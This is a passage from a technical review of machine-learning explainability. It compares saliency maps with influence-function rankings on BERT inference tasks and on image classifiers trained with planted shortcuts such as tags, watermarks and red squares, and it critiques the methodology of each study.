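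For inference, however, they explained 30 predictions on pairs from a different collection, HANS. McCoy and colleagues built HANS in 2019 to expose models that assume a hypothesis follows if it reuses the premise's words. Every word of each hypothesis also occurs in its premise, but only half the hypotheses follow. "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager", but "The managers saw the secretaries" does not entail "The secretaries saw the managers".

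The feature scores were signed gradient times input, and the example scores were influence functions, both for the label that the model predicted. Han and colleagues also released their code, *Influence function analysis*, which shows how they handled the inverse Hessian. It repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow g_{\text{test}} + (1-0.003)\,x - \frac{Hx}{10{,}000}$$

The paper runs the update 2,500 times, estimating $H$ from eight training examples each time, and then divides the result by 10,000. Once the update settles, the final answer is $(H+30I)^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$. The paper lists the damping as 0.003, but the scaling makes the constant added to the Hessian 30. Where the curvature of the loss is much smaller than 30, as it probably is in most directions in a network this size, the influence scores behave like plain gradient dot products.

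Before the comparison, Han and colleagues tested whether influence functions work for BERT at all. For each test input they removed a tenth of the training set, retrained the model with five random seeds, and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction, in percentage points:

| Examples removed (10%) | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00 | −11.62 |
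| Most negative influence | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Influence nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the supporting examples lowers confidence far more than removing random ones, and the effect is larger for inference. So the disagreement on inference can't be explained simply by meaningless influence scores. But the check is coarse, because it removes 1,000 examples at once, whereas part of the comparison below depends on the top ten. It also doesn't control for labels. In the inference example that Han and colleagues print, all the supporting training pairs have the predicted label and all the opposing ones have the other label. If that is typical, removing the supporting examples takes away a large share of the examples with one label, which would make the model less likely to predict that label regardless of what the examples contained.

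### Looking for the salient word in the training set

Han and colleagues first tested whether influential training examples contain the salient word. For each test input, they picked the words with the most positive, the median and the most negative saliency scores. For each word, they collected the training examples that contain it and have the predicted label, leaving out examples with the other label because a word's effect there is only indirect. They then averaged the influence scores over the top 10%, 20% and 50% of these examples, and over all of them.

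For sentiment, examples containing the most positive word generally had more influence than those containing the median or most negative word, but the trend was reversed for inference.

This test suits film reviews, where one word such as "dull" can express much of the judgement, much better than it suits natural language inference. For the pair about the manager and the secretary, the training pairs that most support the prediction include "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". None of the four supporting pairs that Han and colleagues print contains "manager", "secretary" or "encouraged". Like the test pair, they have a large overlap between premise and hypothesis.

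The same four training pairs rank third to sixth in a worked example in the released code, which has the premise "The athlete by the doctors encouraged the senator" and the hypothesis "The athlete encouraged the senator". The most influential training pairs thus seem to depend little on the particular words of a HANS pair. This resembles Barshan and colleagues' finding that plain influence selects the same few examples for many inputs. If so, searching the top pairs for a particular word will mostly find nothing, whichever word the saliency map highlights.

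Another difficulty is that the same word can have opposite saliency scores in different places. In this example, the word with the most positive score is "encouraged" in the hypothesis, at +0.089, but "encouraged" also occurs in the premise, where its score is −0.088. The word-match test looks for training examples that contain "encouraged" and treats the word as support for the prediction, although its occurrence in the premise counts against the prediction almost as strongly.

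Exact matching can fail even for simpler properties. *Under the Influence* tested influence functions on GPT-2-type language models by separating out the training sentences that contain a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a particular fact. A second model was trained without those sentences to check that the first had learned the property from them. The examples the influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. In an experiment the paper describes, Misra and Mahowald removed every instance of the construction in "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the model still learned it from related constructions. A word-match test would count sentences with those related constructions as misses.

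The reverse mismatch is also possible. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that influential training examples may share a pattern that the test input lacks, and a saliency map of that input cannot show such a pattern.

### Deleting a word

The second comparison avoids the search. Han and colleagues removed the most positive, the median or the most negative word from the test input, recomputed the influence of all 10,000 training examples, and measured how much of the top of the list stayed the same. According to the released code, "removing" a word meant hiding it from the rest of the network without closing the gap. The table gives the average share of the top 10 and top 100 examples that remained:

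| Word removed | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Han and colleagues expected the most positive word to matter most, because removing it should make the model less confident in its prediction and might even change the prediction. Removing the most negative word should at most make the model more confident. The results fit this expectation for sentiment but not for inference, so they concluded that the two methods agree on sentiment and "could potentially tell very different stories" on inference.

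Another reading, based on the median row, is that the two methods agree about which words matter at least as well on inference as on sentiment. In both tasks, removing a word with an extreme positive or negative score changes the influence list more than removing a median word. The gap is 33 points for positive words and 46 for negative words on inference, compared with 19 and 9 on sentiment. The apparent disagreement is about whether the words that matter most support or oppose the prediction.

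Even this may partly reflect the size of the scores rather than their sign. In the example about the athlete and the senator, 13 of the 15 words and punctuation marks have negative scores. The most negative is "senator" in the hypothesis, at −0.185, about twice the size of the most positive score. If many HANS pairs look like this, the most negative word often also has the largest absolute score, and removing it ought to have the largest effect. One example isn't enough to establish that, but sorting the words by absolute score instead of signed score would show whether it's true.

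### Should the sign matter at all?

There is a more basic problem with the expectation. Let $m$ be the raw score of the predicted label minus that of the other label, and $p$ the probability of the predicted label. With two labels, the gradient of the test loss is

$$g_{\text{test}} = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

Every training example's influence contains the same factor $1-p$, so when the model becomes less confident, all the scores grow in proportion and their ranking stays the same. Removing the word changes the ranking only if it changes the direction of $\nabla_\theta m$ or flips the predicted label. The size of the change in direction has no necessary relation to the sign of the word's saliency score.

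The ridge model from the previous section shows how badly the test can go wrong. For the input $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives the features scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the influence estimates for the four training examples are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. Removing the first feature brings the first three estimates to zero and leaves the fourth, informative example on top, so the overlap at the top of the list is 100%. Removing the second feature brings the informative example to zero and puts another example on top, so the overlap is 0%. The test would indicate a disagreement because removing the less salient feature changes the top of the list more, even though the gradients behind both sets of scores are exact.

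Flipped predictions complicate the results further. After hiding the word, the released code recomputes the predicted label and computes influence for the new label. With two labels, a flip nearly reverses the ranking, so the old and new top tens would have almost nothing in common. If the overlap without a flip equals the figure for median words, flips in about 11 of the 50 film-review sentences would be enough to produce the 65.2% for positive words. The sentiment result might therefore show only that removing a strongly supportive word sometimes changes the prediction. That would support the saliency map, but it would be little evidence of whether the map and the training examples agree.

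For inference, the same assumption explains the figure for negative words only if the prediction flipped in 17 or 18 of the 30 pairs. That seems too many for words that supposedly oppose the prediction, unless gradient times input often assigns the wrong sign. Han and colleagues don't report how many predictions changed.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The paper gives no margins of error for the overlap rates. As a rough guide, if the overlap for single inputs has a standard deviation of 30 points and the averages are independent, the gap between positive and negative words would be about 1.7 standard errors in both tasks, which is too small to be confident which group has the higher overlap in either. The gap between median and extreme words in the inference task would be more than four standard errors. The evidence for agreement about which words matter is therefore considerably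 stronger than the evidence for disagreement about direction.

The released commands for the comparison also use a single trained model for each task. This matters because *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) found that influence rankings are extremely sensitive to initialization, data order and batch size.

Hiding a word also damages the sentence that both methods are meant to explain. Hiding a noun or a verb probably does more damage than hiding "the", whatever their saliency scores, and this alone may explain some of the agreement about which words matter. A better control would match the hidden words by part of speech and frequency. For each input, the code also hides a random word and a word with a score near zero, but the paper reports results for neither. Results for the near-zero word would be useful because the median word of a HANS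 pair can have a clearly negative score. In the worked example, the median word is "athlete", with a score of −0.049.

Finally, Han and colleagues used only one feature-attribution method. Gradient times input compares each word with an embedding of all zeros, which is not what the model receives when a word is hidden. Occlusion or Integrated Gradients might assign different signs to the same words. The existing word-deletion runs are enough to check this for occlusion, because a word's occlusion score is the change in the model's output when that word is deleted.

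### Why inference might differ

Han and colleagues' explanation, which they had suspected from the start, is that sentiment often depends on single words, while inference depends on relations between words, which a method that scores words one at a time can't express. Influence functions don't identify the relation either, but a reader can look for it in the training examples they rank highly.

To support this, they measured how influence varies with lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They fitted a quadratic curve for each test input. A positive quadratic coefficient means overlap is higher among the most influential training pairs, both supporting and opposing, than among those in the middle. The average coefficient was about 0.0033 for the HANS pairs, almost the same whether or not the model had predicted entailment, and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary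 MNLI pairs.

Han and colleagues then took the HANS pairs that were true entailments and negated the hypotheses, turning "the lawyers saw the professor" into "the lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and a similar coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. Which training examples are influential evidently depends on features of the whole pair. They caution that finding a shortcut in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it.

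This explanation accounts well for the failure of the word-match test and for the opposite signs of "encouraged" in the two sentences, but less well for the word-deletion test. If single-word scores were uninformative on inference, removing a word with an extreme score should change the influence list about as much as removing one with a median score, but it changes the list far more. The saliency map seems to identify the words that matter without showing their combined effect. That would make the map incomplete, a milder fault than contradicting the training examples.

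Another possible explanation is that the results differed because of the data, not the task. The sentiment classifier was explained on sentences from the same source as its training data, while the inference classifier was explained on HANS's template-generated sentences about bankers, senators and athletes. Han and colleagues had influence scores for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs but report neither comparison for them. If the methods agreed on those pairs, the problem would be HANS rather than inference. The much lower overlap coefficient on MNLI pairs is some reason to expect that they would not agree.

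Sentence length is a less likely cause, because the overlap for median words is nearly as high for inference as for sentiment. Removing one word could change the influence list more in a short text, where each word is a larger part of the whole, but median words should then show the effect too.

### Later comparisons

No published study appears to have repeated either test on other texts, images or tabular data, or with a large language model. In 2025, Bacha and George still described research integrating the two approaches as comparatively scarce, and named the work of Han and colleagues as an exception.

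Work on images has mostly combined the two kinds of score without testing whether they agree. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), for instance, splits the output of a stand-in model into contributions from training examples, then traces those contributions back to the pixels of both the test image and the training images. Feature scores and example scores derived from the same sum must be compatible, so they are not independent evidence that the two methods agree.

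The closest thing to a new comparison across families uses scores for a model's neurons rather than saliency maps. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) ranked training examples using scores for individual neurons and compared the result with rankings from influence functions and gradient similarity. The neuron-based method selected very different examples. MNLI was one of the datasets, so this is another case in which the apparent cause of a natural language inference model's behaviour depends on the attribution method.

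Training-data attribution methods also disagree among themselves. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. It grouped the methods by whether they use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from the same group agreed moderately. Rankings from different groups agreed little, and the level of agreement varied by task but hardly by model. A saliency map could therefore agree with one method's list of training examples but not with another's for the same prediction. Because agreement varies by task, a difference between sentiment and inference could also come from the training-data methods alone.

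Schoenegger and Roth also used a less strict measure of agreement. For each test input, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents and fitted a simple classifier to predict from one method's scores which document in each pair another method would rank higher. They suggest that methods with different overall rankings can perform similarly in practice because they agree on these pairwise comparisons. The overlap between two top-ten lists is a much stricter measure, since a small change in scores can move an example from tenth place to eleventh. Using a pairwise measure in the word-deletion test would show whether removing a salient word reorders the whole training set or only the examples near the top.

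## Experiments in which the true cause was planted

When saliency maps and influential examples disagreed in the experiments of Han and colleagues, nobody could tell which was wrong, because nobody knew what the classifiers had learned. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut, which is a feature added to the training examples of one class, such as a hospital's initials in the corner of an X-ray or a numerical rating in a film review. If a model trained on the altered data comes to rely on the shortcut, the experimenter knows at least one true cause of its predictions and can check both kinds of explanation against it.

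Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images whose relevant features were objects at the centre and at the edge, but the network they trained reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. This method can't be used to compare training-data attribution with feature attribution, because a network with hand-set weights has no training examples to score. The alternative is to train the model, then add the planted feature to new images or leave it out and see whether the predictions change.

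### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both families of methods this way. Its models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and told ten dog breeds apart. The planted signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal accompanied a single class, which in the hand X-rays was pre-puberty, one of five age groups.

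To confirm that a model used the signal, they took images that the model did not assign to the signal's class $c$, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to $c$. With $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $x^{+}$ for the image $x$ with the signal added, this gives the spurious score:

$$P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = c \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq c\big).$$

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

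For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which compares two images region by region and equals 1 when they are identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known signal.** The spurious model's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
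- **Cause for concern.** The spurious model's map of a clean image, against the normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a user.
- **False alarm.** The normal model's map of an image with the signal, against the spurious model's map of it. A high value is bad here too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

The hand X-ray experiments included Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive values at each ReLU. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave results close to those of the plain gradient.

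| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | – | 0.61 | – |

The gradient maps highlight the tag when it is in the image, but they score 0.65 against the ideal map when the model relies on the tag and 0.56 when it doesn't. For dog breeds, the normal model scores higher than the spurious one, at 0.76 versus 0.71. A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns very little about whether the model depends on it.

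Some of this may come from the similarity index. The ideal map for a tag is black nearly everywhere, so any faint map will match it over most of its area, wherever the faint map's few bright spots are. The ideal map for a blurred background covers much of the image, so a faint map would match it badly. Adebayo and colleagues describe their bone-age maps as quite faint, so the gap between tag and blur may partly reflect the size of the signals. The blur figures are also uncertain because an appendix table of what seems to be the same comparison gives 0.70 for the plain gradient, not 0.21, with no explanation.

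The cause-for-concern figure is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the tag when it is missing from the image. Yet 0.37 is only weak similarity on their own scale, so the spurious model's maps of clean images do look different from the normal model's. This difference wouldn't help a user who has no normal model to compare with, and it may be no larger than the difference between two normal models trained with different random seeds. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, so they could have checked this, but their tables don't include the comparison.

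*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations from common methods contain substantial information about a model's dependence on an unknown signal, even when the images being explained seem unrelated to that signal. A trained classifier could use this information, although people often couldn't see it.

### The same models, explained by training examples

Adebayo and colleagues used influence functions to rank the training images. Because influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate, they measured each image's influence on a logistic regression trained to imitate the network. The regression used 1,000 numbers computed from the network's internal representations, and its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. The rankings therefore explain a fairly close copy of the model that the saliency maps explain. For 150 test images, the rankings had an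 average correlation of 0.88 with those from representer scores and 0.76 with those from TracIn, so the choice of training-data method probably mattered little.

When the test image contained the signal, a spurious model's top-ranked training images contained it more often than a normal model's. This held for all three signals, including the blur that the saliency maps mostly missed. When the test image was clean, a statistical test showed no difference between the two models' rankings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user has to know the signal in advance to choose the right test image.

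The apparent finding that training-data attribution identified a cause that feature attribution missed rests on two very different statistics. For the rankings, Adebayo and colleagues measured class match, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's true class, and used a significance test to compare its distribution between models. Class match doesn't measure whether those images contain the signal. If every pre-puberty training image has a tag, counting pre-puberty images and counting tagged images give the same number, so a ranking based only on class would score as well as one based on the tag. People usually take a high class match as a sign of a good explanation, but here it rose for the defective models, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that it could give "illusory confidence" in those models.

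The results also differ in form. The similarity index measures the degree of similarity, while the significance test shows only whether a significant difference was found, and it may find none because there were too few images. The test also found no significant difference between normal and spurious models on images with the signal. By the paper's definition that would be a false alarm, and it is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in signal-bearing images.

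A fairer comparison would tag only some of the class's images, so that the effect of the tag could be distinguished from that of the class. For the map, one could divide the tag's share of the total importance by its share of the image's area. For the ranking, one could divide the tagged images' share of the top-ranked images by their share of all training images of that class. Both ratios would be close to 1 for an explanation that ignores the tag.

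### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group heard about possible spurious signals beforehand and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, only the model's predictions, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies. The medians were:

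| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had TCAV and knew what to look for rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned, which seems right if "worked" means that users rejected the model. But with SmoothGrad, the median rating was a point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one in both groups, whereas with influential images it was a lukewarm 3 for both models throughout. The influence rankings responded to the signal in the automated test, but the people who looked at them didn't rate the two models differently, at least by this coarse measure.

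One reason may be that people pay more attention to a model's predictions than to explanations of them. Adebayo's doctoral thesis describes a separate study that covered six kinds of model defect and tested only feature attribution. Participants relied on the predictions rather than the attribution maps to spot a defective model.

### Watermarks that matter and watermarks that don't

The high false-alarm figures raise the question of what causes a saliency map to highlight a tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Feature salience* by keeping the planted feature the same and changing only its relation to the label. They made three training sets from the same 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the class-linked set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, so the watermark carried no information about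 the label. The third set had no watermarks.

The check that the shortcut had taken hold was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

| Model trained on | Class-linked test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
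| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked model's fall from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced data shows that it relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues then applied five feature-attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to every test image with and without the watermark. With $a_i$ for the importance of pixel $i$, $W$ for the set of watermark pixels and $D$ for the number of pixels in the image, they computed

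$$\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W}|a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|a_i|},$$

the average importance of a watermark pixel relative to the average pixel. This avoids the problem with the similarity index, because the dark parts of a map no longer count as agreement.

The ratio was about 2 when the test image had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever set the model had trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve the model, produced a similar pattern. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, also found that popular methods often did no better than edge detection or random baselines.

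The training set explains between 8% and 31% of the variation when the comparison includes the models that had never seen a watermark. But the watermark received the most importance in those models, so a user who took a bright watermark as a sign of a shortcut would be most misled about them, since they couldn't have learned one.

Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The retrained models did about equally well, but adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its area for Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The same happened for Integrated Gradients in the class-linked and balanced models. This is probably because an Integrated Gradients score grows with the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a bright watermark is far from the baseline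 under the usual encoding and close to it under the reversed one.

The same thing happened with a shortcut that covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues linked overall lightness to the class in photographs of animals and vehicles, and the resulting models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of training. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave it more importance in both dark and bright images, and only for models trained with the link, which is what a user looking for this shortcut would want.

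The use of absolute values somewhat weakens this result as evidence against feature attribution. Suppose the two halves of the watermark have scores of +1 and +1 in the class-linked model, where the watermark is evidence for "dog", and +1 and −1 in the balanced model, where its effects cancel. The absolute scores add up to 2 in both models, although the net effect is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values to measure importance that isn't tied to one class, and many people look at unsigned maps. But the signed sum over the watermark would be a natural test, particularly for Integrated Gradients, and it might separate the two models better.

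It is also unclear how much importance the watermark should receive. Part of it may cover a dog's ear, and a good model trained on balanced data may have to subtract the watermark to detect the ear. The watermark would then matter to the model's output without being a shortcut. Even the model trained without watermarks evidently responds to them, since its AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.85 on class-linked data. An explanation that highlights the watermark for these models therefore isn't necessarily wrong about what affects their output. Showing that it is wrong would require measuring how much the output for each image changes when the watermark is added, and comparing that change with the importance scores.

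The experiment is therefore strong evidence that unsigned maps can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a harmless feature that stands out, and weaker evidence that such maps don't depend on the model. Clark and colleagues used one type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, and they did not test training-data attribution. No one appears to have published a reply yet.

### When the cause is missing from the image

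In an experiment by Bacha and George, the model misclassified images because the planted feature was absent, so a map of the test image could not highlight it as in the earlier experiments. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, but not of cows, and trained a network to distinguish the two. The network often classified test images of sheep without the square as cows. For one such sheep, a Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the animal. The most influential training images, ranked by gradient cosine, showed sheep with the red square, and a saliency map over the top training image highlighted the square.

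Both explanations can be correct, as a small model shows. Let $a = 1$ if the animal looks like a sheep and $p = 1$ if the red square is present, with both zero otherwise, and let the score for "sheep" be

$$s = a + 3p - 2.$$

A positive score means sheep and a negative one means cow. A training sheep with the square scores 2 and a training cow scores −2, so the model classifies the training set correctly. A test sheep without the square scores −1, so the model misclassifies it as a cow.

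For this test sheep, gradient times input gives the animal a score of 1 and the square a score of 0. Both scores are accurate, because the animal raises the sheep score and the absent square adds nothing. The prediction is "cow" because of the constant −2, which belongs to no feature. The square's absence matters only when this image is compared with images that have the square, and gradient times input uses a baseline of zeros instead.

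A different baseline changes the picture, as it did in the ridge model. These are the Integrated Gradients scores:

| Baseline | Animal | Red square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A training sheep with the square | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| The average training image (half sheep, half cows) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

When the baseline is a sheep from the training set, the whole drop in the score comes from the missing square. Sarpong and Commey mention baselines of this kind, chosen because the model's output on them is meaningful. However, choosing one requires already suspecting the square, or at least having picked out a typical sheep from the training set. Using the average training image as the baseline requires no such knowledge and still gives the square the largest score. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes another option for Shapley-based scores,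 which is to draw baselines at random from a distribution and average the results. Here, drawing them from the training set gives the same scores as using the average image.

In a real photograph, the result would probably be a strong negative score on an ordinary piece of grass in the bottom right corner. The user would still have to work out from this clue what was missing. If the square appeared in a different place in each training image, the average would spread it thinly over the whole picture, and the clue would be much weaker. Bacha and George compared their method only with Grad-CAM, which has no baseline to change and discards negative values, so it remains untested whether another feature-attribution method would have done better on their network.

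Baselines can also hide a feature that is present. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the baseline's colour. If the planted square had been black and the baseline a black image, the square would have scored zero even in the images that contained it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, propose a way to show the influence of absent concepts without changing the baseline. They say a unit in a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. An image of a class rarely contains the things whose absence identifies that class, so they compute feature scores for the class on images from other classes. In a small test, a network classified images by whether they contained a green pixel. For the answer "no", Integrated Gradients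 highlighted the red and blue pixels of an image without green. When they computed scores for "no" on an image with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score, which showed that the answer depended on the absence of green.

Their larger experiment resembles the one with sheep and cows. They trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. On pictures without patches, the model classified 96% of the benign lesions as malignant. They then trained a second model, penalizing any importance that the map for "benign" gave to the patch. The patch's share of that map fell from 40% to 8%, but the second model still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with patches correctly. The map for "malignant", computed on a benign image with a patch, gave the patch a negative score, so the model was still using the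 lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalizing both maps raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches to 43%. On pictures without patches, average accuracy reached 81%, the same as for a model trained on unaltered data.

For Bacha and George's network, this approach would mean computing scores for "cow" on a picture of a sheep with a red square. Such pictures exist only in the training set. Feature attribution can thus reveal a missing cause when applied to training images, but training-data attribution is used to choose which images to examine.

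### How much did the training images reveal?

The list of influential images in the sheep experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the class-match statistic. Bacha and George define gradient cosine using the test image's true label, here "sheep". Training images with the same label tend to have similar gradients, so sheep tend to rank high, and the training sheep were the images with the square. A ranking unaffected by the square could therefore have produced the same list. A person looking through the list would still notice that all the sheep had red squares, which is useful to know whatever produced the ranking.

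The sign of the scores is also easy to misread. In the small model, a training step on a sheep with the square increases the weight on the animal, the weight on the square and the constant. The increases in the animal weight and the constant also raise the sheep score of the test image. So the top-ranked images push the model toward the correct answer, and removing them would probably make the error worse. The squares caused the error by letting the model do well without learning much about sheep. Someone could find this cause by looking at what the top-ranked images contain, but would conclude from the scores alone that these images were helpful.

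The saliency map over the training image is therefore the only part of the explanation that singles out the square. Bacha and George tested such maps further on small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training dogs. They put the same patch on test ships and looked at the ten most harmful training images for each of five ships. As the share of patched dogs grew, more patched ships were misclassified, and more of the brightest pixels in the training-image maps fell inside the patch. This is consistent with the maps tracking the model's reliance on the patch. However, as more training dogs have patches, more of the ten harmful images will too, and Clark and colleagues' results suggest that maps may mark a conspicuous patch as important whether or not the model relies on it. A control with equal numbers of patched dogs, ships and cars would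 separate these explanations.

The choice of training-data method also matters. When Bacha and George tried influence functions instead of gradient cosine, atypical images often topped the list, which is the problem that relative influence corrects. A user looking for a feature that the listed images share might well miss the square.

### Four possible outcomes

With a planted cause, both kinds of explanation may find it, only one may, neither may, or both may point to the same wrong cause. The experiments fall out as follows:

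| Planted cause | Feature attribution | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag or stripes, present in the test image | Highlights it, but also for normal models | More signal-bearing images, though class match can't isolate the signal |
| Blurred background, present in the test image | Mostly misses it | As for the tag |
| Tag, stripes or blur, missing from the test image | No sign that a user could recognize | No significant difference |
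| Red square, missing from the test image | Grad-CAM misses it | Top images contain it |
| Wrong labels in the training set | Misses them | Finds them |
| Class-linked watermark | Highlights it, but also when it is harmless | Not tested |

The entry on wrong labels comes from Adebayo's thesis. He trained one model on correct labels and another with some labels wrong, and the saliency maps of the mislabelled images looked much the same for both. He cites Koh and Liang as evidence that influence functions succeed on this problem. Wrong labels are the clearest case for training-data attribution, which is unsurprising given the misleadingly labelled antelope images of Yeh and colleagues.

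None of these experiments produced a cause that only the saliency map revealed. A shortcut learned during pretraining, such as from the general text used to pretrain BERT, would be a good candidate, because the ranked training set doesn't include the pretraining data.

The most worrying case is when both explanations agree on a wrong cause, because a user would take the agreement as confirmation. This could easily happen with Clark and colleagues' balanced models. A saliency map highlights the watermark on a test image. If watermarked images also have similar internal representations, a method that relies on those representations may rank other watermarked training images near the top. Seeing the watermark in both explanations, the user concludes that the model has learned a shortcut, although its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the watermark goes with the class. Ranking the training images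 for both the class-linked and balanced models would show whether this happens, but no one seems to have done it.

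## Methods that locate the influential parts of training examples

The red-square experiment used a ranking to find a training image, then a saliency map to find the square within it. This two-step method is called training-feature attribution. It scores the words or pixels of a training example by how much they contribute to that example's influence on one test prediction. Training-data attribution and feature attribution then both produce scores for words or pixels, so they can be compared directly. But most researchers use the method to find out what a model has learned, and they judge it by whether it finds something useful.

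### From examples to their parts

In the notation used earlier, $g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$ is positive when training example $i$ helps the model on the test input. The score of feature $k$ of that training example is the slope

$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_{ik}},$$

where the trained parameters and the Hessian stay fixed while the feature changes. Koh and Liang derived this formula in 2017, with a minus sign because they tracked the rise in test loss. They imagined moving a little weight from a training example to an altered copy of it. The parameters respond to the difference between the two gradients. For a small alteration, that difference is the derivative above times the size of the change.

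Koh and Liang used the formula to design imperceptible changes to training images that flip the model's predictions on test images. They also noted, in one sentence, that it can help identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction, although Bacha and George write that the formula's potential for explaining models went unrecognized.

An alternative to the gradient is to subtract the original example's influence from the altered copy's, which estimates the effect of an edit of any size, such as deleting a word. This seems to suit text better, because replacing one word with another is never a tiny change, but the text experiments below use gradients.

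Logistic regression shows what the gradient scores contain. Let $w$ be the model's weights, $y_i = \pm 1$ the label of training example $i$, $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to that label, and $s = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$. The score of feature $k$ works out as

$$(1-p_i)\big[\,p_i\,(s^{\top}x_i)\,w_k \;-\; y_i\,s_k\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the model's weight on the feature, multiplied by a number that is the same for all features of the example. A plain gradient map of the test input shows the same weights. The second term depends on how the feature relates to the test input. If the first term dominates, the map of a training example will resemble the saliency map no matter which test input it is supposed to explain, so the resemblance will not be evidence that the ranking found the right examples.

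Relative influence and gradient cosine, the gradient-based rankings in the studies below, both divide by the length of a vector proportional to $1-p_i$, which cancels that factor and removes the first term. In a linear classifier, the weights then affect the map only through the Hessian, so they don't affect it at all for gradient cosine, which doesn't use the Hessian. Deep networks are more complicated, but the choice of normalization may also affect how closely the two kinds of map agree there.

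### Finding film ratings

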